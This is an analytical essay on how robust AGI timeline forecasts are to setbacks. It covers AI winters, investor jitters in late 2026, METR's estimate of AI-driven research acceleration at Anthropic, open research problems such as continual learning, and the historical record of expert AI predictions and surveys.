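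This happened at least twice, in periods known as AI winters. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the government's Science Research Council and concluded that the field had fallen far short of its promises, partly because methods that solved toy problems failed on larger ones, where the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. Britain stopped funding most of its AI research, and only a few universities kept substantial groups. Large-scale public funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project.

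The second winter followed the 1980s boom in expert systems. Companies had bought these programs, and often special computers called Lisp machines to run them. The programs were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. Meanwhile, ordinary workstations became powerful enough to replace Lisp machines. The Lisp machine market collapsed in 1987, and the American military research agency DARPA then cut its spending on AI.

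These setbacks did not average out, because many lines of research lost their funding at the same time.

Computer hardware kept improving through both AI winters because the chip industry had many customers outside AI. Today data centres supply about 93% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Xinhua (November 2026), so a modern AI winter would also hurt the company that makes most of the hardware.

Investors began to lose confidence in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). The PHLX index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026). Reuters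 attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026).

None of these worries was about AI failing to improve, so the growth in inputs that forecasts depend on can be at risk even in a year of excellent technical results.

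So far the pressure has affected share prices but not purchases, and Nvidia's revenue has doubled. Spending could still slow, because Nvidia's revenue reflects orders placed earlier, while share prices reflect what investors expect next. Anthropic's accounts are a better guide to how much room the companies have to keep spending. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and it had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026).

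At the third quarter's rate, $895 billion is about thirteen years of revenue. If revenue continued to grow by 47% a quarter, Anthropic would take in that much within two years. The company has in effect bet that growth will continue. Earlier in 2026, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' revenue had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 to date. He thought the crucial question was whether Anthropic could stay close to its long-run rate of tenfold a year. Growth of 47% a quarter is about 4.7-fold a year, which is less than half that rate but still very fast. A third winter would take a much sharper fall in growth, but a technical disappointment could now cause one because the commitments leave so little slack.

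### AI labour as a new input

In 2025, Todd and Erdil could assume that companies mostly had to hire people to get more research labour. AI systems now do part of the work, so research labour can grow much faster than the number of researchers. If it grows fast enough, the limits on money and chips may matter less, and the period of rapid progress may not end around 2030.

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept a small team at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and the team's combined hours came to about two and a half full-time jobs. The team interviewed about fifteen people and went through the company's own data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though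 it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability scale, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

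Unreleased models affected the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the powerful Claude Mythos, and that its rate had not changed, but this argument fails once the internal models are included. He also notes that the result surprised close observers, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

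METR guessed, with what it called substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made it 1.7 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) arrived at the same figure and moved their forecasts sharply earlier. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

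Outsiders can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it used that right to cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said that publishing this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret much of it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. The measured acceleration is therefore much better supported than the explanation for it, though the measurement itself comes from benchmarks on which Anthropic's models are running out of room to improve.

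### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased research labour by much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of algorithms, so the two growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year, two in total. To double the total to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, triple their old rate. If algorithms had contributed twice as much as compute to begin with, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

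Next, researchers need compute for experiments as well as labour. Cotra uses a simple economic model (a Cobb-Douglas function) in which the two are about equally important:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute continues on its previous trend, doubling algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Labour must then keep growing faster than before just to hold the new pace, so the required increase is larger after several months than at the start. Cotra roughly estimates it at tenfold, meaning that each researcher would do ten days' work in a day, which is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff informally put the increase at about twelvefold.

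The estimate is very sensitive to the first two steps. If labour has a weight of two thirds instead of one half, the range of 4 to 9 becomes about 3 to 5, and with a weight of one third it becomes 8 to 27. The size of the speed-up matters just as much. METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. If AI caused 80% of that, the first two steps give a labour increase of about 2.7, assuming that compute and algorithms had contributed equally.

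A separate calculation supports a large increase, but not necessarily a tenfold one. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concluded from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no more verbose. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

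### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A one-time tenfold increase in labour would make little difference to a long-range forecast. The effect could be larger if better AI does more research and so produces still better AI, in a cycle that doesn't require extra chips. Cotra notes that naively extrapolating this cycle would give superintelligence within a year.

For progress to keep accelerating, each round of improvement must produce a larger one. This happens if 10% more research effort leads to models that add another 12%, but if they add only 8%, each round is smaller than the last and the acceleration fades.

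Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages and asks what METR's findings imply for each:

- **Better models provide more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he had believed, because about two years' worth of AECI progress seems to have produced a great deal of labour.
- **More labour increases total research effort.** Here he changed his mind only slightly. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without more compute. But compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and some algorithms may work only at a scale that researchers can't yet test.
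- **More effort produces better models.** This stage looks a bit stronger, since some of the speed-up in late 2025 probably came from factors other than AI.

He adds that anyone who doubts AI supplied much labour should be more impressed by the last stage. Anthropic's progress did speed up, so if labour grew little, each unit of effort must have achieved more, unless hiring or experiment compute also accelerated. Overall, he finds the evidence for a self-sustaining loop real but far from overwhelming.

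Data from OpenAI suggest that experiments may already be a bottleneck. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that between July and November, researchers there increased their use of AI roughly tenfold and the amount of code per contributor rose steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Researchers could be running better experiments instead of more of them. If they aren't, much of the extra labour is being wasted.

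AI labour also costs money. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) estimates that in July and August the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers doubled their use of AI in about five weeks, to at least $7,500 a day each. Even if the cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, dprkay thinks the company can afford only a few more doublings. Models may well become cheaper to run, but for now AI labour depends on the same chips and funding as the older inputs.

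### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a simpler explanation. The pace of progress on the ECI roughly doubled after reasoning models appeared in 2024, but nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not speed up similarly until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI systems doing research, so Anthropic's may just be the result of adopting large-scale reasoning training a year later.

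This fits Epoch AI's conclusion that reasoning models drove the earlier acceleration, and METR's view that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also fits METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers, which is what one would expect if OpenAI's earlier speed-up had already raised the industry's baseline.

One difficulty for this explanation is that Anthropic released a model with reasoning training in February 2025, well before its acceleration, so the explanation works only if the company didn't do such training at scale until late that year. METR also saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, and still attributed most of the *current* acceleration to AI. Both accounts could be partly right if reasoning training started the acceleration and AI labour sustained it. Dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by progress about 1.6 times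 as fast as before, matched the data quite well. Hiring may have helped too. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one of them called it the biggest factor.

The two explanations imply different forecasts. If reasoning training caused the acceleration, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new rate until that training can take no more compute, and then slow down. If AI labour caused it, the rate should keep rising as the models improve. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, according to Cotra and Denain. That is harder to attribute to reasoning training, because reasoning training comes after pretraining.

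Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. When one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, the company credited more compute and organisational investment. This is what one would expect if Todd's and Erdil's arguments are right.

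But in an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). He may have been describing a change since October, or speaking more loosely than the report. Measurements deserve more weight than an interview, and those available from Anthropic and Google DeepMind conflict.

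A forecaster who accepts METR's explanation should extend the period of fast progress. In the earlier example, if the yearly chance of AGI stayed at 10% until 2035 instead of 2032, the chance by 2040 would rise from 55% to 65%. But a disappointing model would also slow later progress by leaving its developer with less research labour for building the next one, on top of any effect on investors.

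## The view that unsolved research problems set the date

Some researchers think AGI needs certain abilities that present methods do not produce, however far they are scaled up. Until someone finds out how to produce each of these abilities, they argue, progress on everything else brings AGI no closer. On this view, forecasters can't predict when AGI will arrive by counting chips, money or even AI labour. Benchmark scores don't help them predict it either, because benchmarks mostly test what present methods can already learn, and so scores can keep rising while the other abilities are still missing.

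On this view, a setback is evidence that an unsolved problem really is holding up AGI. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know how hard a missing ability is. She thinks it equally likely that researchers have a 20% chance of solving it each year or a 2% chance. At the start, she sees a 50% chance of a solution within about eight years. If five years pass without one, she should put almost three quarters of her probability on the 2% case. She then has to look another nineteen years ahead for a 50% chance of a solution, which is about sixteen years later than her original date.

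### Learning on the job

The unsolved problem that has received the most attention lately is continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience. Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it "a huge huge problem" in a 2025 essay for his show, the Dwarkesh Podcast. The weights of a language model, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed once training ends. A model often improves when a user corrects it during a session, but the improvement is lost when the session ends. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes.

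He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to do tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips, and he rated their work five out of ten. He thought that if AI progress stopped completely, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. For example, an AI video editor would know his preferences after six months as well as a human editor would.

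In a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Ryan Greenblatt doubted that this problem had to be solved before AGI. He thought that AI systems learn from feedback much as people do, but are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example. He thought both weaknesses were shrinking. He added that models doing autonomous software engineering usually failed for other reasons, such as being confused.

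A model might also not need to change its weights if it could keep six months of work in its context window, the text it can consult while answering. The newsletter Interconnects made this argument in 2025, calling continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem", and predicted something that felt like rapid adaptation by 2027.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel objected that this kind of memory takes up far too much space. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, each token (a word or part of a word) in the context takes up 320 kilobytes. In training, the same model has only about 0.075 bits of weights for each token it reads, since its 70 billion 16-bit weights store what it learned from 15 trillion tokens. The context memory therefore uses about 35 million times as much space per token. Developers have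 ways to shrink it, but Patel thinks models will have to compress what they learn into their weights, as people seem to do.

He described one technique that might work, on-policy self-distillation. A copy of the model that has been through a long session acts as the teacher, and developers train the original to make the same predictions without seeing the session, so they don't have to define a checkable reward. Another obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training tends to overwrite old knowledge. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers it "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company to build agents that never stop learning.

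Forecasts of when continual learning will be solved have already proved too optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. But in late November 2026, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still held that models lacked basic learning abilities and that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". Because "satisfying" is vague, Douglas's prediction could still be defended, but only weakly.

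Some progress may be hidden from outsiders. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's company, seemed to have a model that updates its weights while it reads. The evidence was an investor's remark about an imminent launch, a researcher's post on X and the guesses of unnamed experts. Sutskever said nothing, and no launch seems to have followed, so the report should hardly change anyone's forecast.

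### Sample efficiency and generalisation

Sutskever considers a different weakness more basic. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a competitive programming student who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. He suspected that companies design training tasks with the benchmarks in mind, which would explain why a model can get excellent scores but, when asked to fix one bug, bring back the previous one. He expected a hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform everything.

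A closely related weakness is poor sample efficiency, meaning that models need a lot of data to learn something. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as many.

Larger models learn more from each token, so one might hope to close the gap with size alone. The scaling law that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law, makes that look hopeless:

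loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and E is the loss that no model can get below. If the model were infinitely large, the middle term would fall to zero and the last would remain. A developer who had previously balanced size and data to make the best use of computing power could then cut the data by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β) without raising the loss. With the fitted values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, that factor is about 8.5, though Dwarkesh Podcast's version puts it at roughly ten. The calculation assumes an unchanged design and data of the same quality. A new kind of model could do better, and people who think unsolved research problems set the date say one is needed.

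Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mostly because developers got better at filtering text and generating synthetic text. This supports the claim that models have not become much better at learning, but it also shows that a field can make a lot of progress without solving that problem.

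Poor sample efficiency may not matter much where practice is plentiful. A company trains a model once and then sells its skills in billions of sessions, so even very wasteful training can be profitable. Sample efficiency matters more where practice is scarce. Dwarkesh Podcast points out that a developer can set a thousand copies of a model to work on the same software problem, but Amazon would block a thousand bots trying the same checkout. That may be why progress in operating ordinary websites and applications has been slow, even though the results are easy to check. Developers can build copies of popular websites for practice, but they can't copy an election campaign or a ten-year-old business and run it a thousand times.

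### Understanding the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models lack a world model, an internal model of how the world behaves that lets an agent predict the results of its actions. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, as much as all the text used to train a large language model. To give models a world model, he proposes training them on video. The model would predict an abstract summary of what comes next and ignore details such as the movement of leaves, because predicting every pixel is impossible.

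LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to build such systems at his own company, AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. There is some evidence for the approach. In June 2025 his group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot data. It controlled a robot arm in an unfamiliar laboratory and picked up and placed new objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. But those are simple tasks, and the success rate is far too low for a factory.

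LeCun and Patel disagree about what current AI lacks. LeCun thinks that text gives models too little information about the world. Patel argues that sensory data can't be what makes people intelligent, since people who are blind or deaf from birth are as intelligent as anyone else. On his account, AI's difficulty with physical work is another case of the sample-efficiency problem. A person can learn to operate a robot by remote control within hours, so the hardware is already good enough for useful work, but millions of hours of demonstrations haven't taught AI to do the same.

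In January 2022, LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By the end of that year, ChatGPT could answer such questions. LeCun can fairly reply that describing a push in words is easier than planning one, and that robots are still clumsy, but he was wrong to say that text didn't contain this knowledge.

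### Reliability over long tasks

Small error rates compound over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, the model finishes about 37% of the time. To finish a 1,000-step task 99% of the time, it needs a 99.999% success rate per step. LeCun has used this argument against language models in general, because they produce text one token at a time. The argument is much weaker if a model can notice and repair its mistakes, and the growth of METR's time horizons suggests that models increasingly can.

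Even when a model can repair some of its mistakes, there is still a large gap between usually succeeding and being dependable. Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, which the best models had reached by late 2026. If it is equally likely to fail in any hour of work, its 99% time horizon would be about 35 minutes. An employer who can't check the work would have to go by the 99% horizon.

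In 2023, Patel asked Sutskever what the reason would be if language models proved economically disappointing. Sutskever named reliability, though he thought disappointment unlikely. Andrej Karpathy, who led the computer vision team for Tesla's driver assistance, said in October 2025 that each further "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the last. A system that scored 90% on a benchmark would look nearly finished but would have reached only the first nine. Karpathy thought his team had managed two or three nines in five years.

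Long tasks are often messy as well. 80,000 Hours (2025), a career advice organisation, contrasts making an accurate medical diagnosis, which AI can already do, with guiding a patient through six months of treatment. Researchers have few good measurements of such work. Robert Wiblin reviews some attempts to measure it, including simulated vending machines and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

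### Driverless cars

People who expect unsolved research problems to delay AGI often point to driverless cars. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in a talk that his eleven-year-old son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was determined that his son wouldn't need one. In 2016 Ford promised large numbers of fully autonomous cars for ride services by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road within about a year.

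By then cars could already handle most ordinary driving, and the remaining problem was rare situations. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange event, and a car meets each kind once in a million miles on average. It then meets one of them about every 1,000 miles. American drivers have a police-recorded crash roughly every 500,000 miles. If every event the car can't handle causes a crash, it must handle 998 of the 1,000 kinds to match that rate. A 50-mile demonstration drive will look excellent long before the car reaches that level.

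Most companies gave up on driverless cars. Uber sold its driverless division in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, and Lyft sold its own in 2021. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had funded, closed in 2022. General Motors stopped paying for its Cruise robotaxis in 2024, after a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit.

Waymo, the former Google project, kept its funding and continued its work. In October 2020 it opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix. In February 2026 it said it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

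The forecasters missed the date by years, though engineers later reached part of the goal. Someone who predicted in 2015 that a driverless taxi would carry paying passengers somewhere by 2020 was right, but ordinary people could not stop driving by then and still can't six years later. An error of that size is a complete failure for a five-year forecast, but it would have mattered much less if Urmson had said 2040.

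The self-driving analogy is better evidence for slow progress than for a missing idea. Waymo got its taxis working through more driving data, detailed maps, better learned models and remote staff who can advise a car when it has trouble, rather than through a single discovery. Someone who thinks unsolved research problems set the date can reply that this was a workaround. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even counting the teenager's sixteen years of physical experience, Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that this is a thousandth or less of the data that Waymo and Tesla needed. Waymo's taxis operate even though no one has solved the problem of making a car learn to drive as efficiently as a teenager.

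### Gates that opened without a new idea

Other problems that were supposed to hold back AGI have been solved in a similar way. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) lists general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning as problems that people once thought we only had to solve to reach AGI. Learning from a few examples came with GPT-3, which was essentially a much bigger GPT-2. Reasoning came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, an idea that was simple in hindsight but took OpenAI nearly two years after GPT-4 to make work.

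Yet AGI hadn't arrived. Patel wrote that if he had seen Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He concluded that intelligence involves more than he had realised, and he defended making the criteria for AGI stricter. He expected that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and would earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but that he would still be saying AGI needed something else.

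That is a sensible response to a surprise, but it makes the view hard to test. Someone who always expects another unsolved problem after the last one never has to count a solution as progress towards AGI. Part of Patel's forecast may also come true early. Anthropic's revenue alone would exceed $200 billion a year by mid-2027 if it kept growing at its third-quarter rate.

Few people who hold this view say in advance what would change their minds, and Patel deserves credit for doing so. Besides giving a date of 2032, he has proposed measuring how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, and testing whether an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Erdil has made predictions for 2027 that bear on the same research problems. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the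 Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The games would be a weak test of sample efficiency if the AI could first practise each one for a thousand years.

People who hold this view have a good reply to the list of research problems already solved, which is that a single unsolved problem is enough to delay AGI. If nine of ten necessary abilities arrive by 2027 and the tenth takes until 2045, AGI arrives in 2045, and the nine successes will have made people too optimistic. This follows if the tenth ability is necessary and nothing else can speed up the search for it. Critics such as Hubert Dreyfus, Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet have debated whether narrow systems can supply generality, which is a separate question.

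Patel himself no longer believes that nothing else can speed up the search. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build AGI. Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected superintelligence by 2030. He wrote that earlier in the year he would probably have said it was at least "the better part of a decade" away. He still thought the underlying research problem was unsolved, but he had changed his mind largely because of progress in mathematics. AI had gone from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find new fields of study. Patel replied that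 AI had solved the Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

He thinks AI research suits such systems even better, because companies want better scores from it, such as a lower pretraining loss, and don't much care about theory. Cindy Wu argues that turning a vague ability into a score that a model can't cheat is most of the work of making AGI. Patel replies that general improvements show up on many measures at once, as they did with reasoning models, which researchers first developed on school mathematics and simple code. That is true of past advances, but nobody yet has an agreed score for learning a job over six months. The vagueness that makes this problem hard to test could also make it hard for an AI researcher to solve.

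An unsolved research problem might also slow AI research without stopping it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* treats weak generalisation and poor sample efficiency as slowing every stage of progress. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each now takes 50% longer, or 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The total rises from 21 months to 31.5, but each advance still takes half as long as the one before.

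How much a missing ability should affect a long-range forecast depends heavily on whether AI research requires it. If AI can do most AI research without learning on the job, Patel's failure to get a decent video editor in 2026 is compatible with AGI by 2030. But if research depends on noticing small failures over months and learning from a handful of expensive experiments, the same weakness would also hold up AIs doing research, and another few years without a solution should push the forecast back sharply.

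## The view that no forecast at this range has earned trust

Asking how far a setback should move a forecast assumes that the forecast was worth something to begin with, and some critics don't accept that. People trust weather forecasters because anyone can check thousands of their forecasts against the weather. Nobody can do the same for AGI forecasters, because AGI hasn't arrived.

The arrival of AGI is a single event, which is not enough to test a forecaster's accuracy. If a forecaster keeps giving 70% to events that really have a 50% chance, it takes about 25 resolved forecasts before bad luck becomes an unlikely explanation for her results. Neither outcome could refute someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. On this view, it is premature to ask whether a median of 2045 is robust, because a forecast can be stable and still be far from the truth.

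### The early record

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the prediction. By 1965, after eight years of slow progress, no program was close to the title, but Simon remained confident. He wrote that year that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do", and he was wrong again.

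Simon was not typical, though. Sarma and colleagues note that the early hype came from a few prominent people, while others, such as the mathematician Claude Shannon, were much more cautious. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the British researcher Donald Michie polled people at a London lecture series in 1972, and most of them expected human-level AI to take fifty years or more. AGI had not arrived by 2022, so that majority has not been wrong so far.

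*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of the whole record of AI predictions. It uses a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, which two researchers had compiled by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the median answer from a group of experts.

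Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 predictions by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The experts often disagreed with one another by fifty years. The fifteen predictions that had failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. Research on expertise finds that people develop good judgment when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right, and AGI forecasters have neither advantage.

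The study is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. A third of the predictions fall within one ten-year band, which is only a loose cluster. The coding also loses information. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that recoded the same data, points out that "within about 100 years" gives an upper limit, which is different from predicting that AI will take about 100 years. Michie's poll of dozens of people apparently counted as one prediction, the same as one journalist's guess. The failed predictions were also bound to be fairly short-range, because by 2012 a prediction made in 1970 could have failed only if it gave a date within 42 years.

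A forecaster can honestly keep predicting that AGI is twenty years away. If she believes that AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, her median will be about twenty years ahead, and next year it will still be twenty years ahead. But at that rate AGI had a seven in eight chance of arriving between 1950 and 2010, so by 2010 she should have begun to doubt the 3.4%.

### A median that moved thirteen years

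Since 2016 researchers have had better data than scattered quotations. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues asked nearly identical questions of people who had published at leading AI conferences. These are the median dates for high-level machine intelligence (defined by tasks) and full automation of labour (defined by occupations).

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Years ahead | Full automation of labour |
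|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

The 2016 date for full automation comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gives it as 122 years away.

In the six years to 2022, the first median moved one year earlier and the second moved about 26 years later. Over the next year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, they moved 13 and 48 years earlier. It is hard to call a median robust to near-term setbacks if one year of progress can move it by 13 years.

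Sampling luck probably doesn't explain the change. Grace and colleagues expanded their survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, but found that this had no notable effect on the answers. They also tested the shift in forecasts for full automation among respondents who saw one version of the question, and found it statistically significant. Small groups can shift this much by chance, however. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the median forecast of researchers surveyed in both 2016 and 2019 moved from 2062 to 2076. That shift was larger and in the opposite direction, but was not statistically significant.

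The thirteen-year shift also reflects only a small change of mind, equivalent to adding about one percentage point to the yearly chance of AGI. If that chance is the same every year, a median 38 years away implies a yearly chance of about 1.8%, and a median 24 years away implies about 2.8%. Long-range medians are fragile because small changes in a low yearly chance move them a long way.

Nearer dates moved much less. The forecast year for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence went from 2029 to 2027. Both surveys also included the same 32 specific tasks, most of them expected in less than ten years. The median dates for these tasks moved one year earlier on average, though 11 of them moved later.

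The surveys also count against the idea that AGI is always forecast to be about twenty years away. Sarma and colleagues observe that the 2047 forecast falls within the old window of 15 to 25 years, and they leave open whether anything has changed. But researchers' forecasts put AGI 45 years away in 2016 and 38 years away in 2022, and the distance should not have nearly halved since 2016 if they were repeating the same number.

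### Two ways to ask the same question

Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked, for each, how many years it would take for a milestone to become that likely. They gave the other half three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and asked how likely the milestone was by the end of each. A person with settled beliefs should give the same forecast either way, but the first group's answers put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which version of the question gives more accurate answers, so the published forecast of 2047 weights them equally.

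The raw answers show the same inconsistency. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years, while others asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median answer of 30%.

Adamczewski also reanalysed the 2023 survey data. He combined the questions about tasks and occupations, and used the median respondent where the original analysis had averaged everyone's probabilities. The new median was 2073. The same survey can therefore yield 2047, 2073 or 2116, depending on choices that have nothing to do with AI. He is only moderately confident that combining the questions is right, and has very little confidence in his way of averaging. He advises against quoting a single year, and would instead say that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable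 (80%) by 2103. That summary still hides a great deal of disagreement, because the middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

A two-year delay in AI progress is small next to these differences. It is also smaller than the gap by place of study, since respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest.

Framing effects distort comparisons over time less than they distort the forecasts themselves. In 2023, even the version of the question that produces later dates gave 34 years, less than the 37 years from both versions combined in 2022. The surveys are therefore decent evidence that researchers became more optimistic about the pace of AI, though poor evidence about the year AGI will arrive.

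### RAND's assessment

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the main forecasting methods for RAND and concluded that none has a record on AGI. They disclose that language models drafted most of their text, under the direction of human researchers who checked and revised it. Their judgments of each method are sensible:

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | Respondents know the technology | Answers depend heavily on wording |
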